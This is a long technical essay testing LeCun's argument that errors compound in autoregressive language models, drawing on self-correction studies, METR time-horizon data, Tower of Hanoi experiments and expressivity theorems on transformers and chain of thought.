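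| Test | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (specialist knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| LogiQA2 (logic puzzles) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

On the mathematics problems, the reasoning models recovered more than twice as often as ordinary models, though most of their flawed attempts still failed. On the logic puzzles, they did worse than ordinary models. These rates probably overstate how often models repair a mistake, because the list of failures includes "lucky guess", meaning a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, and every lucky guess counts as a recovery.

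Comparing attempts at the same problem avoids part of this difficulty. Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. In the model's thinking version, attempts that contained a self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same problem. In the ordinary version, the difference was 8 points. This is still a correlation, but the difficulty of the problem cannot explain it.

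Other measurements look much less favourable. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reasoning models write after their first candidate answer. More than 90% of their reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. But these percentages include reflections on answers that were already right. They also leave out any mistakes a model fixed before its first candidate answer, and models took longer to reach that answer on harder problems.

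*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that when DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after giving an answer, it corrected only five failed answers, and in all five it changed only the formatting. If reasoning models correct their mistakes, they seem to do it mostly before they answer, and a final check adds little.

To recover, a model has to notice its mistake and then find a better continuation. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models without special training in reasoning and found that they failed mainly at noticing. Even when shown where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems. *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (2026) used an outside checker to detect violations and made the model try again after each one. Among 187 such cases in a set of questions about images, only 23 still ended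 in a wrong answer, and in 15 of those the model had repeated an equivalent error. The tasks differ too much to compare these rates directly. The second result also depended on the checker, so it is not evidence that the model could have recovered alone.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that do their intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of written text. On 32% of questions, the models settled on one answer and then switched to another, and 52% of those switches ended at the correct answer. Even without written text that might hold them to their first choice, the models ended at a wrong answer in nearly half of the switches.

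### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the total is 40 and the word "apple" has the value −15, the right reply is 25. The researchers can generate as many new dictionaries as they like, so contamination is not a problem.

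They tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families, and told them to reply without any intermediate text. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, even though the small ones could already do a single step.

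Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the turns went on, whereas LeCun's formula assumes that it stays constant.

Accuracy could be falling because the text is getting too long for the model, or because the model's earlier mistakes are causing new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past replies with invented ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

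Increasing model size fixed only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. This may be because larger models are better at continuing any pattern in the text, including wrong answers. LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate was therefore too optimistic for ordinary models, since one error makes the next more likely.

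But Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to think before each reply were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Prompting ordinary models to write a chain of thought did not have this effect.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations and do not decide between them. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a right answer rather than a likely continuation. Or the models may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes their thinking from earlier turns. The second explanation has some support, since the thinking did not refer back to earlier answers, and ordinary models also improved when the researchers removed old turns from their context. If it is correct, the models were ignoring their mistakes and had not learned to find and repair them. Ignoring mistakes works for a running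 total only if the model can still get the correct total from somewhere.

Telling the models to verify the previous total at every turn helped much less. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Thinking greatly increased how much a model could do in one reply. When the prompt listed many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 could not add up the numbers for more than about six words without a chain of thought, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432. If every error were final and equally likely at each step, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. It may have made errors more often than that, since it could correct some of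 them before it answered.

Adding numbers is a narrow test, and Sinha and colleagues present their results as observations about current models, "not inherent properties of transformers". They also read records of failed runs on three more realistic tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They estimate that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the test. These estimates come from reading the records and lack the control that made the main experiment convincing.

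### Mistakes that change something

A model can correct a wrong sum by recomputing it, but an agent that has paid a bill twice has to get the money back. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made in simulated environments, including telephone and banking services. They restored the situation just after each mistake and had 12 models continue from there. The best model recovered fully in only 16% of its runs, and in 27% when it received guidance on how to repair the damage. Many of the mistakes produce no sign that anything is wrong. For example, the software reports success if an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line.

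These figures are low partly because the standard is high. For a full recovery, the agent must correct the error and complete the task, and in the customer-service tasks it must also tell the user what went wrong. Most runs began with another model's mistake. Fifteen of the mistakes were provably impossible to fix, but Dokme and colleagues had demonstrated a fix for 57 others, and no model corrected 12 of these under any condition.

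In one group of tasks, telling the agent that it had made an error, or even where the error was, barely changed how often it corrected the error. Guidance on how to repair it raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 runs, so noticing the error was not the only obstacle. Completing the task is also a poor sign of recovery, since in another group 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

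This is the best evidence for what remains of LeCun's premise. The (1 − e)^n formula still applies to errors that an agent never repairs, and Dokme and colleagues show that agents could have repaired many of these. They did not measure how often agents make such errors, so we can't tell from their results how quickly success falls with length.

### Imitation or autoregression?

LeCun could accept that reasoning models recover and still argue that he was right about models that only imitate human text. On this view, developers fixed the problem by adding reinforcement learning, which, like DAgger, gives a model practice on its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues point out that in 2015 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a cure for exposure bias.

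The results for GPT-2 fit this reading well, and so does the contrast between ordinary and thinking models in the running-total task. But accepting it means giving up LeCun's claim that autoregressive generation itself is to blame. If a change in training fixes the problem, autoregressive generation isn't the cause, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero is as autoregressive as the pretrained model it came from. LeCun was still making the claim in his slides in September 2025, about a year after the first reasoning models.

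Even the narrower claim is too strong if it covers every kind of imitation. DeepSeek-AI also trained several smaller models on R1's outputs (distillation) and reports that they reason better than the ordinary versions of the same models. A model that imitates text full of false starts and corrections can learn to make corrections. Published human writing contains few corrections because writers usually delete their false starts. The weakness may therefore come from the examples rather than from imitation itself.

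Wang, An and colleagues (2026) still defend the original premise in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, writing that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself. This is true only in the sense that the model cannot delete a token. Their method divides the text into segments, then erases and rewrites those in which the model was most uncertain. On the 2025 AIME, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 21.5% before training and 44.8% with this method. Reinforcement learning without erasing, using the algorithm that DeepSeek-AI had used, achieved about four-fifths of that gain, bringing the average to 39.9%.

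## How does success fall as tasks get longer?

Under LeCun's formula, an AI agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time should complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time and four-hour tasks one time in sixteen. The best data on this come from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. They show that success falls as tasks get longer, though probably not exponentially, and that newer models can complete much longer tasks than older ones could.

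### A half-life for AI agents

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long skilled people took to do them. They then had AI agents attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to the human working time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes them much faster than a person does, and, as one of the main authors stressed in a later note for METR (2026), the horizon is not the length of time it can work alone.

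Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a simple explanation for these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent which has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human working time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate makes success decay in the way a radioactive substance does, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life:

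$$P(\text{success at length } t)=2^{-t/h}$$

This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. It is more useful than the original because METR scores only the final result, so mistakes the agent corrects along the way don't count as failures. Ord thought the good fit suggested that tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

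Since the model has only one adjustable number, it makes definite predictions. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon must also be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon:

$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.322$$

The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured figure was 15, well within the noise. The prediction is much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

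Kwa and colleagues had already found that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The constant hazard rate in Ord's formula implies a factor of only 3.1. Models fail at short tasks more often than the formula predicts, and their success rate then falls more slowly on long ones.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve with a second parameter, κ:

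$$P(\text{success at length } t)=2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When κ = 1, this is the constant-hazard model, and when κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For the human testers, κ was about 0.37. If κ is 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low κ and was puzzled that it did not, though he noted that the data for any single model are noisy.

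The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. For Opus 4.5, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while κ = 0.6 implies 15 seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but Ord says it gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Nobody knows which curve is right, because METR has too few very short tasks to measure success at that level.

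### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within each task. So a falling hazard doesn't by itself show that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task, which would be the opposite of compounding errors.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate across all tasks falls to 50% at 49 minutes, which is its 50% horizon. The last column shows the prediction from a single constant hazard with the same 50% horizon.

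| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average | Single constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 62% | nearly 100% | 81% | 91% |
| 49 minutes | 3% | 97% | 50% | 50% |
| 490 minutes | 0% | 71% | 36% | 0.1% |

The hard tasks cause nearly all the failures at seven minutes. At 490 minutes only the easy ones still succeed, so the average falls slowly. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the hazard was falling, although every task in the example follows Ord's original formula exactly. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

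METR's tasks do seem to be a mixture of this kind. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. METR plans six runs of each task. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on each of these tasks, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of them. Much of the apparent risk per minute therefore comes from differences between tasks, some of which the model can do and some of which it can't. The model may fail more often at longer tasks mainly because they are more likely to contain something it can't do, in which case trying again won't help.

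Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no log-logistic curve or curve of Hamilton's kind, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs contain more information. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two separate runs at a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that a single run at a two-hour task succeeds, because both involve two hours at the same risk. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the second hour of a long task is safer than the first, so a single run must last longer than two hours to be as risky as the two one-hour runs together. If the hazard rises, a single run of less than two hours is as risky as the pair.

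When Zhao applied this test to METR's records, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in the original data, the results favoured a rising hazard. On the newer suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

A rising hazard would fit the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues, in which ordinary models became less accurate after making mistakes. But the test cannot distinguish a rising hazard from differences between tasks. Suppose that a model always solves some tasks and never solves others. Two runs then succeed exactly as often as one, and the test shows an extremely steep rise in hazard, even though chance plays no part in whether the model solves a task. Zhao concludes that researchers would have to vary the length of the same task to tell the two explanations apart, but METR's data contain each task at only one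 length.

The time a task takes people may also be a distorted measure of its difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

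It is therefore still unclear whether success decays exponentially within a task. METR's average curve is not exponential, but that is not evidence for or against LeCun's formula as a description of individual tasks.

### A falling error rate

The curve's position matters more than its shape. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the 50% horizon for most of the models below. The last entry comes from an estimate METR added in May 2026.

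| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

If the hazard were constant, GPT-4 would fail in about 16% of the human minutes it attempted, and Opus 4.6 in about 0.1%. Both models' chances of success would still fall exponentially as tasks got longer. In Ord's formula, the chance of success depends only on t/h, the ratio of the task's length to the model's 50% horizon. When the hazard halves, h doubles, and so do the 80% and 99% horizons. The model is then as likely to succeed at a two-hour task as it was at a one-hour task before.

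This is roughly what has happened. In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. Hamilton's estimates of κ changed little as models improved, and nearly all the progress came from a parameter that lowers the hazard by the same factor at every point in a task.

The length of tasks that models can usefully do can therefore keep doubling even if success decays exponentially with length. The decay would limit that length only if the error rate stopped falling at some level. The trend up to 2026 shows no sign of such a level, though it can't rule one out.

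The recent figures are very imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR calls its measurements above that length unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

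METR also gives clear instructions for the tasks and scores them all automatically. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic and quotes METR's admission that very few are "punishing". A test in which the agent can usually try something else after a mistake is a poor measure of how quickly irreversible mistakes accumulate.

Another complaint is that 50% success is a low standard. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all. He is right that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to what a model can do reliably, as Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes shows. But the 80% horizon has grown at about the same pace, so the improvement extends beyond tasks that models complete only half the time. Marcus also points out that there are no measurements at 95% or 99%.

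Evidence from ordinary work is less encouraging. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares projections based on METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their own use of AI. He finds that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time at these companies are far shorter than the projections imply, and that at OpenAI their length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. Work inside a company is messier than benchmark tasks, so the error rate per hour of human work may depend as much on the kind of task as on the model.

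On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

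### The Tower of Hanoi

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in many ways besides length, but researchers can add steps to a puzzle without changing its rules.

In an early study, *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers but only 4% of pairs of four-digit numbers. They argued that the models were matching fragments of calculations seen in training rather than carrying out a general procedure. They also proved that if each step has some minimum chance of error, the chance of a correct result falls exponentially with the number of steps. Like LeCun's argument, their theorem leaves open how small that minimum can be. The models they tested came before reasoning models.

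Two years later, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

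Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models were nearly perfect at five disks (31 moves), but their accuracy had collapsed by ten (1,023 moves). In River Crossing, another puzzle, they failed at a version that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models delay the collapse but "ultimately encounter the same fundamental limitations" as ordinary ones.

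A small, constant error rate can make success drop suddenly in the Tower of Hanoi, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A "collapse" therefore need not mean that something breaks at a certain size. If a model gets one move in 200 wrong and never recovers, it solves 86% of puzzles with five disks, 53% with seven and 0.6% with ten. The number of moves grows much more slowly in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces change places. *LEAD* (2026), which uses both puzzles, gives its length as (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so it takes 31 pieces on each side to reach the 1,023 moves that the Tower of Hanoi needs for ten disks. On a graph of success against n, the same error rate therefore produces an abrupt drop for the Tower of Hanoi and a gradual one for Checkers Jumping.

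The best-known reply is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections is that the models had to write out every move and could run out of space. At about ten tokens per move, a 13-disk puzzle would take some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models were allowed, but a ten-disk puzzle would take only about 10,000. Output limits explain the failures on the largest towers, but not the failure at ten disks, unless the model also wrote out the moves several times in its chain of thought.

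The other objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, but the test wrongly marked the models as failing. That mistake does not explain the failures on small, solvable puzzles, which are evidence against a simple error rate per move. A model that gets 31 moves right in one puzzle but cannot manage 11 in another is having trouble with something other than length. The *Comment* also says that solution length "poorly predicts problem difficulty".

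It also reports that several models did very well when asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. This shows that they could state the method, which is not surprising, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the training data must contain many solutions. Carrying out 32,767 moves without a mistake is a different ability, which the models didn't need here because a computer can run the program.

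### A million moves without a mistake

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that never corrects its errors would need an error rate of about 7 in 10 million per move to have a 50% chance of getting every move right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) agree with LeCun that a model with any persistent tendency to make errors will almost surely fail after enough steps. But they completed all the moves correctly with GPT-4.1 mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model, for a few thousand dollars.

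They did this in three ways. First, they divided the task into single moves and made a fresh call to the model for each one. Each prompt contained the strategy and the current position, and the model replied with one move and the resulting position. Since the model never saw a long history, its earlier mistakes could not make new ones more likely. *LEAD* uses the same technique, which it calls atomic decomposition, as one of its baselines.

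Second, the program chose every move by vote, asking the model for the same move until one answer led every other by k votes. Third, before counting the votes, it discarded replies that showed signs of trouble, such as excessive length or the wrong format.

Voting is so effective because a wrong answer has to win by the full margin. Suppose that each vote is wrong with probability e, that the votes are independent, and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins by k. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the right answer wins by k, and this sequence is ((1 − e)/e)^k times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the chance that the vote ends in the wrong answer is

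$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^{k}}$$

For a model that gets 1% of moves wrong, the results are as follows.

| Required lead (k) | Errors after voting | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four requires slightly more than four votes per move on average, or about 4.3 million model calls in total. Raising the required lead by one vote makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the program can handle a task about 99 times as long with only one more vote per move. The model's own error rate stays at 1%. LeCun's formula still holds for the system, but its designers can make the system's error rate as small as they like with few extra votes.

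All of this depends on the votes being independent, and voting cannot help in a position where the model usually picks the wrong move. If one position in every 100,000 were like this, the full puzzle would contain about ten, and the attempt would almost surely have failed. It succeeded, which suggests that the model met no such positions in this puzzle, or that discarding the suspicious replies was enough to deal with them.

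The result refutes the claim that any system built on an autoregressive model must fail at very long tasks. It doesn't show that the model could have written a million correct moves in a single pass, because an ordinary program stored the position, divided up the work and counted the votes, and people supplied the strategy. This error-correcting procedure is closer to the verifier in Miranda's example than to a model that detects its own mistakes.

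It also works only for tasks that someone knows in advance how to divide into small steps. Each step must need only a little information about what came before, and the right answers must look alike so that the program can count them. The Tower of Hanoi meets all of these conditions. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Nobody can write out the steps beforehand, and a model that saw only the current state of the code would lack the information it needed most, a record of earlier attempts.

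## What has been proved that next-token models cannot do?

A measured failure rate can always improve with the next model, but LeCun's second argument is about what a language model can compute at all. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he called the reasoning of language models "very, very primitive" because "the amount of computation that is spent per token produced is constant". A network with 36 or 92 layers runs through the same layers for each token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible to answer, while people spend longer on harder problems. Asked whether this was a fundamental flaw, LeCun said yes. He had said earlier in the conversation that language models "certainly can't plan".

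Several theorems come close to this argument. They are all narrower than what LeCun said, and most depend on conjectures that nobody has proved.

### Answering immediately

LeCun's premise is slightly wrong. The arithmetic per token grows as the text gets longer, because a transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. But the number of layers stays the same, so the number of steps that must happen one after another does too.

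Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, worked out what this means for a transformer that reads its input and answers immediately. They compared it with a circuit of simple gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if most of them are. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the depth stays the same for inputs of every length and the number of gates grows only polynomially with input length.

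A transformer of this kind can solve only problems in TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can do the work of each layer, and the number of layers is also fixed, so stacking these circuits gives a circuit whose depth doesn't depend on the length of the input. The proof assumes that the network stores each value in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length, which is about enough to record a position in the text.

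One task this may exclude is tracking five cups through a long list of shuffles. The cups start in the order ABCDE. Swapping the first two gives BACDE, and then moving the last cup to the front gives EBACD. The task is to say which cup is in the middle after a thousand such shuffles. The order of the shuffles matters, unlike the order of numbers in a sum, which a shallow circuit can compute by counting how often each number occurs. Shallow circuits can still handle four cups by using an algebraic trick to break the shuffles into simpler parts, but the trick fails with five.

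David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. If circuits of fixed depth could solve it for lists of every length, the two classes would be the same. The impossibility result for the cups therefore depends on the classes being different, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* notes that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

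Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that networks that store numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, are equivalent to shallow circuits without majority gates. It has been proved unconditionally that such circuits cannot tell whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd or an even number of 1s.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their result applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve the same problems on short ones. In the cups example, even a fairly long input can count as short, because a network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,024 shuffles to one in ten rounds. If each round took five layers, a network with 100 layers could in principle handle about a million shuffles, though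 training might not find that solution.

### What intermediate tokens add

Merrill and Sabharwal also mention that their theorem does not cover a model that conditions on its own previous output, as language models do whenever they write more than one token. In the cup problem, a model can write down the arrangement after every shuffle. It then only has to read the last arrangement and apply the next shuffle, which takes the same small number of layers each time.

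Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch on freshly generated lists of shuffles. Accuracy was mostly around 20% without a chain of thought, the same as guessing one of five, and high with one. In a third version, the researchers trained the model to output the same correct partial results but did not let it read them back, and it still did badly. The chain of thought helped because the model could use an intermediate result as the input to the next step.

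*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's power depends on the number of intermediate tokens it can write. The last row of the table comes from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of n tokens | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (an amount that grows like log n) |
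| About n | Among other things, anything that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking five cups |
| Up to a polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

In the proofs for the larger numbers of tokens, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records the symbol the machine wrote at one step and the direction in which it moved, so the text serves as the machine's memory. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the network adds up the moves so far, finds the most recent step at which the machine was in the same place, and reads the symbol the machine wrote there.

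These constructions use a simplified form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens) and a slightly modified network. The survey cites a 2026 paper by Hongjian Jiang and colleagues that gets the result in the last row with softmax attention, the kind real models use. The results all concern what some setting of the network could do, and none guarantees that training will find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times probably takes too much computation to be practical.

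The theorems therefore support LeCun's argument only for a model that has to answer at once. He partly conceded this in the interview, when he said that the computation is "proportional to number of token produced in the answer". A reasoning model uses more computation on a harder problem by writing more. LeCun expected systems that plan before they answer to appear within a few years, but he thought their design would be "extremely different from" that of autoregressive models. He expected them to search an abstract space for a good answer by optimisation and turn it into text only at the end. The reasoning models that followed later that year were still autoregressive.

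Writing more also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, as in LeCun's first argument, but if it writes less, it may not have enough sequential steps.

LeCun's preference for thinking outside language has some theoretical support. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which run their layers repeatedly on internal numbers before they write anything. It cites a proof that these can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do, with no more iterations, and another that they can do strictly more when the number of iterations is logarithmic. The cups example suggests why. Each loop can combine all the neighbouring pairs of shuffles at once, so ten loops may replace a thousand written steps. But this is an argument about efficiency, and LeCun claimed that models using chain of thought cannot reason.

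### Texts that are easy to check but hard to write

A different theorem concerns the autoregressive form itself. Suppose each text in a collection consists of a list of prices, a total, and a selection of items whose prices add up to exactly that total. Checking such a text takes only addition. A model that can write every text of this kind, and writes no others, must never write a list and a total that no selection can match. It therefore has to compute whether a matching selection exists before it finishes writing the total. With 100 items there are about 10³⁰ possible selections, and no known method solves every such problem quickly.

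Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem about this difficulty in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. For some collections of texts that are easy to check, no standard autoregressive model gives a probability above zero to all the right texts and no others. More training data or computation doesn't help. The number of parameters would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, in effect so that the model could store the answers in advance. The theorem assumes that NP-complete problems, a large family of puzzles that includes the one about prices, have no efficient solution even with a moderately sized table of precomputed hints. Most computer scientists believe this assumption, which is stronger than the conjecture that P differs from NP.

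*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) contains a related theorem that needs only the weaker conjecture. If an efficient program accepts or rejects the texts of an efficient autoregressive model, in some cases no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly the texts that pass. Running the original model and keeping only the texts that pass does work, but it may take a very long time.

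These are real impossibility results, and they are much closer to LeCun's position than the error formula is. But they apply only to a model that writes the final text directly. Lin and colleagues show that the limit does not apply if an autoregressive model can first choose hidden variables that don't appear in the text. In the example, it could pick some items and add up their prices before writing the list, the total and the selection. A reasoning model whose chain of thought is not part of its answer can do the same. However, nobody can then efficiently calculate the probability of a given answer, because many different hidden texts could lead to it.

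Energy-based models, which LeCun recommends, avoid this limit in another way. They assign a score to a complete text, so they can represent any collection that is easy to check. But they lack an efficient way to produce a text with a good score. For the price puzzle, finding one may require the same search that made the puzzle hard. The theorem therefore supports using LeCun's design to judge answers, but it does not guarantee that the design will find them.

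### Must a language model hallucinate?

LeCun also said in his slides for the 2023 debate that autoregressive models cannot be made factual. His reason, which he gave in an interview with Lex Fridman, was that models hallucinate, or make up false statements, because their errors compound (*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*).

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that certain models have to make things up, for a reason unrelated to writing one token at a time. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume ideal conditions in which the training data contain no errors and each document states at most one such fact.

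Suppose that half of the training documents each state a fact, such as what someone ate for lunch, that occurs only once in the training data. By a statistical estimate that goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, about half of the facts in new documents will then be ones the model has never seen. A model that predicts human text well has to match this proportion, so about half of the statements it writes will also be new. Nothing in the training data shows which new statements are true, and far more of the possible ones are false than true, so nearly all of the model's new statements will be false.

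With n training documents, the simplest form of the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{share of facts seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\times\text{facts}}{\text{possible hallucinations}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

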